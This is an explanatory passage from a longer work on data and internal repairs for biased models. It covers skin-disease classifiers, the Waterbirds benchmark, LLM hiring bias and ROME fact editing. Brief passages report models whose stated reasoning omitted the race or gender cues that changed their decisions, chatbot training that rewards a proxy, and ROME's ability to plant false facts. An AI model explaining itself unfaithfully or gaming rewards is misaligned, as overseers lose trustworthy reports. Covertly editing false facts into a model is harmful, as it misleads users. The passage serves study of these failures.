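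The improvement did not necessarily extend to other uses of face analysis. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including ones that decide whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Collecting more faces can also mean using people's pictures without their consent. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to have them used for face recognition. Of the three companies in the first audit, IBM had the largest remaining gap, and it left the face recognition market in 2020, so nobody can track its product any further.

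### A direct test on skin disease

Research on skin disease offers a cleaner test, because the researchers could train the models themselves. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), 656 photographs of light and dark skin with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, including uncommon diseases. They tested existing models on these images and measured the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen malignant case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUC was 27–36% lower than on the models' original tests, and every model did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the DDI images, the gap between light and dark skin closed.

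They also found that dermatologists, who label many training images by eye, were themselves less accurate on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Adding photographs of dark skin labelled this way would give a model more examples of the missing group, but also more wrong labels to learn from. Biopsies removed this problem from DDI but kept the dataset small. An early version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), lists sample size as a limitation and explains that building a dataset with a biopsy for every lesion takes a lot of expert work.

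*DDI-CoCo* (2024) later reproduced the gap between skin tones and its reduction after fine-tuning, but its other results complicate the explanation. Models trained on ISIC 2019, a large public archive, did better when the lesion contrasted strongly with the surrounding skin, and fine-tuning on varied images narrowed that gap too. A dataset balanced only by skin tone could therefore still have too few low-contrast lesions. The Fitzpatrick scale, the usual measure of skin tone, is also uncertain because, as *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out, it was not designed as a general scale of skin colour.

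The latest measurement suggests that missing diseases now matter more than missing skin tones. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 35,346 images, mostly of lighter skin and of growths that might be cancer. They then kept its parameters fixed and fitted linear probes to its activations. On the familiar kinds of growth, the probe scored 0.62 in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. On a varied US collection dominated by eczema, infections and other conditions missing from the training set, it scored 0.21 across seven broad categories. The gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups on DDI was 0.14 for this model and ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the four models tested. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, did worst on the darkest.

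These figures do not show that the skin-tone gap has disappeared. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the difference between the best and worst groups can't be negative, so chance alone would produce some gap. The two effects are also on different scales, because guessing scores 0.5 on DDI's two categories, malignant and benign, but about 0.14 on seven categories. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin.

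Kunwor and colleagues also used the activations to work out what kind of repair the cancer model needed. A model that had never learned the names of the new diseases might still place similar cases close together in its activation space. To test this, they measured the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours that had the same diagnosis, then subtracted the share expected by chance. The cancer model scored 0.42 on the kind of images it was trained on and only 0.06 on the unfamiliar diseases. DermLIP, a model trained on a wide range of skin conditions, scored 0.23 on those diseases. With ten labelled examples per category, DermLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41, while the cancer model remained at 0.19. The pattern is only suggestive because it comes from four models, but the neighbour check requires no further training, so a clinic that already has some labelled images could use it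 to choose which model to adapt.

### What balancing and extra data can leave in place

A model can still treat men and women differently after a developer has balanced its training data by gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) studied models that name the objects and activities in photographs. They measured how well a second classifier could guess a person's gender from the correct labels, and then from the model's predicted labels. If it guessed better from the predicted labels, the model had amplified the link between gender and activity. When they balanced the data so that each label appeared equally often with men and women, the models still amplified the link about as much as before.

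The cause is features that nobody labelled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but many of the cooking pictures include children. The model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will predict cooking too often for women. Occupation classifiers can also use gender as a cue, and balancing the data on every such cue would require knowing all of them in advance. Wang and colleagues instead trained the model against a second network trained to predict gender from the model's intermediate activations. This reduced the amplification and kept most of the accuracy.

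Adding data sources can also do harm. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied health-care models trained on records combined from several places. More records usually help a model, but records from a different hospital may reflect different patients, equipment and recording practices. If these differences outweigh the benefit of more records, the larger dataset makes the model worse. Shen and colleagues found that extra sources lowered overall accuracy in some cases and accuracy for the worst-served group in others. They recommend measuring how far a new source differs from the intended setting before adding it.

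### The wrong label in a representative sample

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault that changing the mix of patients in the training data would not have repaired. American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input, and patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

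The label caused the problem. The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost. Costs are easy to get from insurance records, and sicker people tend to cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care.

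A hypothetical example shows why better sampling would not have helped. Two patients each have four chronic illnesses. The White patient's care costs $10,000 a year, while the Black patient's costs $8,200 because she sees a doctor less often. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000.

1. The algorithm learns to predict the cost of patients with records like theirs. The Black patient's record shows fewer visits and lower past bills, so it can predict a lower cost without knowing her race.
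2. A perfectly representative sample contains many such patients, each with their true cost. The prediction for her settles at $8,200, which is correct.
3. She falls below the threshold, although she is as ill as the White patient who is admitted.
4. Adding more Black patients makes the estimate of $8,200 more reliable, so the error in who gets help remains.

To repair the algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions on the same patients with different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the algorithm's maker on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. A count of diagnoses is still an imperfect label because it misses unrecorded illnesses, which are likely to be more common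 among people with poor access to care. Chatbot training can go wrong in a similar way when it rewards something that only resembles what the developers want.

### Repairing a finished model

An employer that screens job applications with someone else's language model can't rebalance the model's training data or change its labels. The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared this instruction with editing the model's activations. They had models decide whom to interview from real information technology CVs, changing only the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and the results are averages over all four.

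In a simple test, the warnings kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the gap rose from 2% to 11%. Across the models and settings, gaps reached 12% and consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from the company description made little difference.

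Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6–9% when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the demographic signal had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

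For the internal repair, they used short artificial texts about people of different races and genders, separate from the CVs. At each layer they computed a direction u from the difference between the two groups' average activations, adjusted for how much each number normally varies and scaled to length one. They then found b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. While the model reads a CV, the edit replaces each activation vector v with

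v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The term v·u is the current activations' position along the direction. If one group averages 2 and the other 6, then b is 4, and the edit moves every candidate to 4. The edit therefore removes the difference between inputs along that direction, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount to every input. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and every word.

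With the edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit also worked when the CV had no name that signalled race but listed membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Removing names from CVs would not have prevented bias based on these memberships. Nguyen and Tan had earlier tried a different method on smaller models, which roughly halved racial bias but generalised poorly to new prompts.

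The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position along u to zero instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings that had shown no bias, the midpoint edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%.

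The results favour the internal edit over prompting, but Karvonen and Marks did not compare it with fine-tuning, which they acknowledge might also reduce some of the bias. They tested only two racial groups and two genders, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. The edit also requires access to the model's activations. Employers have that access if they run an open model themselves, but not if they pay for answers from GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, so Karvonen and Marks could test only prompts on those models.

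## Waterbirds: a classifier that relies on the background

Karvonen and Marks had no fine-tuned model to compare with their edit, and a real CV has no agreed right answer. The two approaches are easier to study on Waterbirds, a set of doctored photographs with a deliberately introduced fault. A model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background usually indicates the right answer, and the model tends to fail when it doesn't, for instance when a gull appears in a forest. Medical models can fail in the same way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from metal tokens specific to each hospital.

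### A fault built into the data

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting each bird out of its original photograph and pasting it onto a background of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (one of two kinds of forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, have very different sizes.

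| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, say that the smallest group, with 56 images, shows waterbirds on land. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four sizes but swap the two kinds of bird, which would make landbirds on water the smallest group.

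In the 5,794 test images, unlike the training images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough rare cases to measure. The same is true of the validation set, 1,199 images that researchers use to choose between versions of a model.

A model that used only the background would classify 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) correctly, but it would get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. Its accuracy on the group where it did worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so even a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

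The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds in forests. Wong uses a simplified mathematical model to explain how this can happen. A rule based on the background fails on only 240 training images, and a large network can memorise those from incidental details. If the birds are harder to tell apart than the backgrounds, a rule based on the bird leaves doubtful cases in every group, so the network would have to memorise more. Training favours the solution that needs less memorising, but the details memorised from the 56 images don't help the network classify a new waterbird in a forest.

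### Balancing the groups

The simplest repair is subsampling, which deletes images at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. For Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images and discards more than 95% of the training set. The background no longer predicts the bird, so the network has to rely on the bird itself. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws equally often from each group during training. Each waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Wong notes that this repetition makes the network more likely to memorise those few images.

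Idrissi and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with subsampling and 87.6% with reweighting, a difference within the variation between runs. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a mathematical reason why deletion can help. It analyses a linear classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. When extreme values are fairly common, the larger group has more of them and can push the boundary towards the smaller group.

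Discarding 95% of the images does so little damage here partly because the network was pretrained on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on all 4,795 images, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%. Subsampling also did worse on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction. It scored 68.9%, nine points below the best method Idrissi and colleagues tested.

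Their most surprising result was that standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds without balancing. They had tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Balancing added less than four points to what this selection achieved. When they selected by average accuracy instead, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy across their four datasets fell by 15.6 points for standard training and 10.4 for subsampling. A small set of labelled rare cases can therefore be valuable for choosing a model, even if it isn't used for training.

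### Training for the worst group

Reweighting fixes the groups' weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts them during training. Standard training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all the images. Group DRO looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) ],

where ℓ is the loss on an image x with label y, and the sum runs over the n_g training images in group g. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.2 for waterbirds on water, 0.3 for landbirds on water and 1.2 for waterbirds on land. The average over all images is about 0.14 and would hardly change if the last group improved. The group DRO loss is 1.2 and can fall only if that group improves. In practice, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with a high loss and scales each update by the weight of the image's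 group.

Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which few of the blond people are men, group DRO with ordinary settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for hair colour, the same as standard training. To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters, which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group, because small groups are easier to memorise. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with ordinary settings, 84.6% with the penalty and 90.5% with both changes.

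After a wider search for settings, group DRO reached 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for reweighting and 63.7% for standard training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. As with the wholesaler's balanced emails, accuracy rose on the rare cases and fell somewhat on the common ones.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, but the labels don't have to be exact. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

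### Deleting the images that do the damage

Balancing deletes images at random from the larger groups, although some images probably do more harm than others. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses data attribution to choose which images to delete. The method first estimates a number τ(z)_i for each training image i, which measures how much that image helps the model classify another image z correctly. It assumes these effects add up, so the predicted result for z is the sum of τ(z)_i over the training set.

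The method then averages τ over the validation images in each group g to get τ(g)_i. Finally, it combines the groups into one score for each training image,

A_i = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)_i / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g),

where ℓ_g is the original model's loss on group g. Groups that the model serves badly count for more. A negative score means that the image hurts those groups on balance, so the engineers delete it and train again.

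On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 87.2% using group labels only for the validation set. A second version, which uses no group labels, reached 81.0%. It looks for validation images whose predictions depend on different training images from the rest and treats them as a group. Both versions take much more computation than balancing, because Jain and colleagues usually estimate τ from 100 models, each trained on half the data.

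The scores can also help explain a fault. In a version of CelebA used to tell young people from old, balancing would require deleting about 30,000 of 50,000 images. D3M deleted about 10,000 and gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 68.5% for balancing. The fault came partly from labelling errors, not only from a shortage of young men and old women. The most harmful images included people labelled as young and grey-haired, and many images in such categories had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair marked as grey.

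### Retraining only the last layer

To find out whether a network that relies on the background has learned anything about birds, Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained on the usual skewed images and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the original test images to 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. A network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water scored 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on the original test images.

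The network's last layer adds up weighted evidence from the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if positive numbers favour "waterbird", a gull might contribute +2 and the forest behind it −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". If the forest contributed only −0.5, the total would be +1.5 and the classification would be correct, although the network would be no better at detecting gulls.

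Their repair, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the network on the skewed training set as usual.
2. Discard the last layer and keep all the others fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer to a small set of images in which the four groups are equally large.

For Waterbirds, they used about 500 validation images and a penalty that makes the new layer ignore most of the network's 2,048 features. They fitted the layer to ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. With only the 56 waterbirds on land from the training set, worst-group accuracy still reached 90.2%.

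This data intervention works because the model's internals already represent what a waterbird looks like. The balanced images are needed only to determine which existing features the last layer should rely on. Fitting the new layer selects those features automatically, so nobody has to identify them by hand.

Some of those features came from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds. A new last layer on a network trained only on ImageNet scored 88.7%, and fine-tuning that whole network on the balanced images gave 89.3%. Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. On CelebA, however, the method reached 85.0% without ImageNet, probably because the dataset has enough faces for a network to learn useful features from scratch.

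How well the method works also depends on how closely the misleading cue follows the label. In an experiment with coloured digits, Kirichenko and colleagues varied how often each class of digit had its usual colour. When the colour matched 80% of the time, a network with a retrained last layer scored 93.8% on the worst group, close to the 94.5% of a network trained on data with no link between digit and colour. When the colour always matched, the score was 77.3%. The original network had got every image in its worst group wrong, but it still contained some information about the digit's shape.

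Retraining the last layer can't correct every bias. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. When shape and texture conflicted, the original network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures whose natural textures had been replaced, and the share rose to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%.

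Other work also questions whether retraining the last layer is enough. In Wong's age-estimation example, training on balanced data with the features fixed left more bias than fine-tuning the whole model. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

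### Which scores can be compared

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent. Each column comes from one study, and the first row is the starting score. The first three studies used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and Jain and colleagues used the same architecture for all their methods.

| Method | Group labels needed | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
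|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None, except to choose settings | 63.7 | 85.5 | 74.9 | 57.9 |
| Reweighting | Training and validation | 88.0 | 87.6 | – | 81.2 |
| Subsampling | Training and validation | – | 89.1 | – | 85.5 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 87.1 | – | 72.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | – | – | 92.9 | 89.0 |
| D3M | Validation | – | – | – | 87.2 |
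| D3M without group labels | None | – | – | – | 81.0 |

Comparisons across columns are unreliable because scores for standard training vary by almost 28 points and those for group DRO by almost 19. The choice of settings can therefore matter as much as the choice of method. In Kirichenko and colleagues' runs, the original network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, depending on its settings. After they retrained the last layer, the range was only 88.0% to 93.1%, so the repair worked well even on badly tuned networks.

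The last column is the widest comparison within one study, and last-layer retraining ranks first in it. Jain and colleagues point out that it had an advantage because it trains directly on the validation set. That set contains 133 waterbirds on land, while the training set has only 56. D3M finished less than two points behind without training on the validation set.

### Switching off the parts that read the background

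The methods in the table change what the network learns from. An engineer could instead look for the components that respond to the background and switch them off. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) applies this idea to CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a bird without training on Waterbirds, by checking whether the image is closer to the text "waterbird" or "landbird".

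CLIP's representation of an image is largely a sum of contributions from its attention heads, so one head's contribution can be removed without recalculating the others. The TextSpan algorithm searches for short descriptions that match what each head contributes, such as "Image with a seagull". If the descriptions show that a head specialises in a misleading property, the engineer sets its direct contribution to zero. The paper uses this method to reduce CLIP's reliance on spurious cues in Waterbirds and reports results for each combination of bird and background for three model sizes.

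The edit requires no retraining and no group labels for the images, but someone has to decide which properties are irrelevant. Its results don't belong in the table above, because CLIP is a different kind of model and never trained on the images that Sagawa and colleagues deliberately skewed. Any reliance on backgrounds comes from CLIP's original training data.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) takes the same approach further by separating the heads that represent the species from those that represent the background. The descriptions fit this division fairly well. The species heads match descriptions of seagulls, grouse and penguins, and the background heads match descriptions of Alaskan mountains and an urban park. In some models the species heads also match descriptions of dogs, cats and sheep, so "species" is a loose label for them.

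Reading descriptions works only if they are accurate. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, avoid that step by measuring what each component does to the output. Their method, COAR, switches off a random subset of components and records how strongly the model still favours the correct answer for an image. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they switched off 5% of its 22,720 filters at a time and repeated this 100,000 times. They then fitted a linear model that estimates the output as

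b + Σ w_c, summed over the components c left switched on.

The weight w_c estimates how much component c helps or hurts performance on that image, and b is a constant. D3M, which Ilyas and Mądry also worked on, makes the same kind of estimate for training images instead of components. D3M deletes the images that hurt performance on the worst group and then retrains the model, while COAR edits the finished model by switching off the filters that hurt performance on a chosen set of images. Shah and colleagues list improving performance on badly served groups as one of five uses for such edits. To do this for Waterbirds, an engineer would still need some images known to show waterbirds on land to measure which filters hurt performance on them.

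COAR's linear estimate is imperfect. For the ResNet-50, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true effects of switching off new random subsets containing 5% of the components. Estimates made by switching off components one at a time, the more obvious way to measure their importance, had a correlation of 0.34. When Shah and colleagues doubled the share to 10%, COAR's correlation fell to 0.48, so larger edits are harder to predict. They also warn that setting a filter to zero gives the later layers activations unlike those they normally process, so it does more than remove the filter.

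Jain and colleagues' comparison can be used to rank the ways of changing the data on Waterbirds. It doesn't include switching off components, so it can't show whether that works better than changing the data.

### When there are no counterexamples

Even 56 waterbirds on land are enough to make a balanced set, but subsampling can't balance a dataset in which some groups have no examples. Suppose a classifier learns to tell nurses from doctors using texts in which every nurse is a woman and every doctor is a man. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave nothing, because there are no male nurses or female doctors. Reweighting and group DRO can't help either, since both need at least one example from every group.

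Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method called SHIFT for removing such unwanted cues. It is the demonstration that Marks cited in the discussion of Google DeepMind's results. It replaces the missing examples with a person's judgement:

1. Sparse autoencoders break the language model's activations into features.
2. The method estimates which features affect the classifier's answer and how they influence one another, and arranges them in a graph called a feature circuit.
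3. A person inspects the features in the circuit and decides which are irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example.
4. The engineers ablate those features, so the classifier has to rely on the ones that remain.

Retraining on balanced texts would use examples of male nurses and female doctors to train the classifier not to predict profession from gender. SHIFT gets the same information from the person who rejects the pronoun feature. That person has to recognise every important gender cue, and some features may be hard to judge. For example, a feature that responds to maternity wards could reflect either a nurse's work or an assumption about the nurse's sex.

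The autoencoder also has to find the cues, and the earlier tests on artificial data suggest that it may miss many of them. Even if SHIFT removed every feature labelled as gender, the classifier might still detect gender in activations that the autoencoder had failed to separate. When the cue consists of known words, deleting them from the text is simpler.

Collecting a few counterexamples may also be easier than training an autoencoder. On Waterbirds, 56 rare images were enough for last-layer retraining to reach 90.2%, although the network had already learned good features from ImageNet. The argument for SHIFT is therefore strongest when not even a few dozen counterexamples are available and the misleading cue is too varied to delete from the text.

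## Wrong facts: editing weights where a fact seems to be stored

A language model can answer most questions about a subject correctly and still get one fact wrong. It may name a chief executive who left last year, or put a museum in the wrong city. The developer wants to correct the answer however users phrase the question, without changing the model's answers about other facts. One approach, called model editing, is to find the parameters that store the fact and change them.

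Most experiments replace a true fact with a false one, which is the reverse of a repair. Researchers can then check that the model gave the true answer before the edit and did not already assign a higher probability to the false one.

### Causal tracing on one sentence

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the activations that a model relies on to recall a fact. One of its examples is the Space Needle in Seattle. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives probabilities for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

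1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations at every word and layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before they reach the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one word and one layer put back the activations saved in step 1. The later layers continue from there.
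4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, then repeat step 3 for the other words and layers.

The tracing effect is the probability in step 3 minus the probability in step 2. For example, if restoring one layer brought the probability back to 0.47, the effect would be 0.469, about half of the 0.922 that the noise removed. Hase and colleagues usually restored five neighbouring layers at once. The method is a form of activation patching, which Han and colleagues used on word problems, but it uses noise instead of a reworded problem.

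Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. Surprisingly, restoring middle layers at the last word of the subject ("Needle") also helped. Restoring layer 15 alone at that word recovered 8.7 points on average. The MLP parts contributed up to 6.6 points there and the attention parts only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLPs take in a subject's name and add stored information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

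### Rewriting one matrix

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), puts this explanation to the test. An MLP contains two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second, W, as a memory. An input vector k, the key, represents the subject, and the output v = Wk, the value, represents what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Collect the vectors that enter W at the last word of the name in about 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle". Their average is the key k.
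2. Search for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that word. A second condition keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. Change W so that it returns v for k while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution,

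Ŵ = W + (v − Wk) rᵀ, where r = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The column v − Wk is the correction, the difference between the output the engineers want, v, and the current output, Wk. The row rᵀ scores how closely an input x resembles the key. The score rᵀx is 1 for k and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records which input patterns are common, so patterns that many subjects share count for less in the score. For the Space Needle, the new matrix returns Wk + 1 × (v − Wk) = v. A subject that scores 0.1 receives a tenth of the correction.

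A matrix made by multiplying one column by one row has rank one, which gives the editing technique its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify which layer someone has edited. This could be useful because, as Meng and colleagues warn, the editing technique can also plant false information in a model.

CounterFact, a dataset built to test ROME, contains 21,919 false statements, with rewordings of each and questions about similar subjects. The table gives results for 7,500 of the statements in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often it still gave the old answer a higher probability for similar subjects, where that answer remains correct.

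| Repair | New answer, original wording (%) | New answer, reworded (%) | Old answer, similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to subjects it didn't apply to, and limiting the weight changes made the edit fail on most rewordings. ROME largely avoided both problems. But the fine-tuning changed only one layer and trained on only one statement, so the table doesn't show what fine-tuning on a well-made dataset could do.

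### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues based their case for a link between tracing and editing on averages. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last word, where the average tracing effect was also large. Hase and colleagues checked whether the link holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that many seemed to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. Some appeared in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

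They then edited each fact at nine layers and measured success as a share of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability. The correlation between the tracing effect and success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

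The correlation could be weak partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they judged edits on reworded prompts or by their effect on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location might seem more useful. Across all the variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer did.

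Both sets of results can be true because tracing finds where the model carries a fact when it works normally, while an edit only has to change the final answer. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add 5 points in favour of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 9 points for "Paris" could outweigh them, even though the model never stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues suggest this kind of overriding as a hypothesis, but acknowledge that it is surprising because a model's layers are not interchangeable. They also credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last word, where ROME works better on average than at other words.

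*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a 2025 post on the ICLR conference blog, examines the reverse question of whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. It deals with truthfulness in general, not single facts. The model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads and is tested on questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method used linear probes to pick the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, then steered the model at those heads. This made the model more truthful, while steering at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. That looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

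The post then replaces the simple steering vectors with optimised ones, which are trained on pairs of true and false answers and applied only at selected heads. Optimised edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as the same training applied to all the heads, but edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. Of 24 heads picked at random, five matched the full training when edited alone, and none of the five had scored well on the probes. The chosen heads stood out earlier mainly because the original steering vectors were far from the best possible. A layer or head can therefore be a good place for a repair without being the source of the fault, and a study that reports a successful local repair needs random locations for comparison.

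### Editing the components that look facts up

The best defence of localisation is *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICML 2025. Guo and colleagues accept the criticism of causal tracing but attribute the problem to that kind of localisation, not to localisation in general. Causal tracing measures a component's effect on the final answer, so it tends to pick components that turn a fact into an answer in the required format. Editing those components may stop the model from answering one form of the question while leaving the fact in place. Guo and colleagues wanted to edit an earlier stage, where the model looks up what it knows about a subject.

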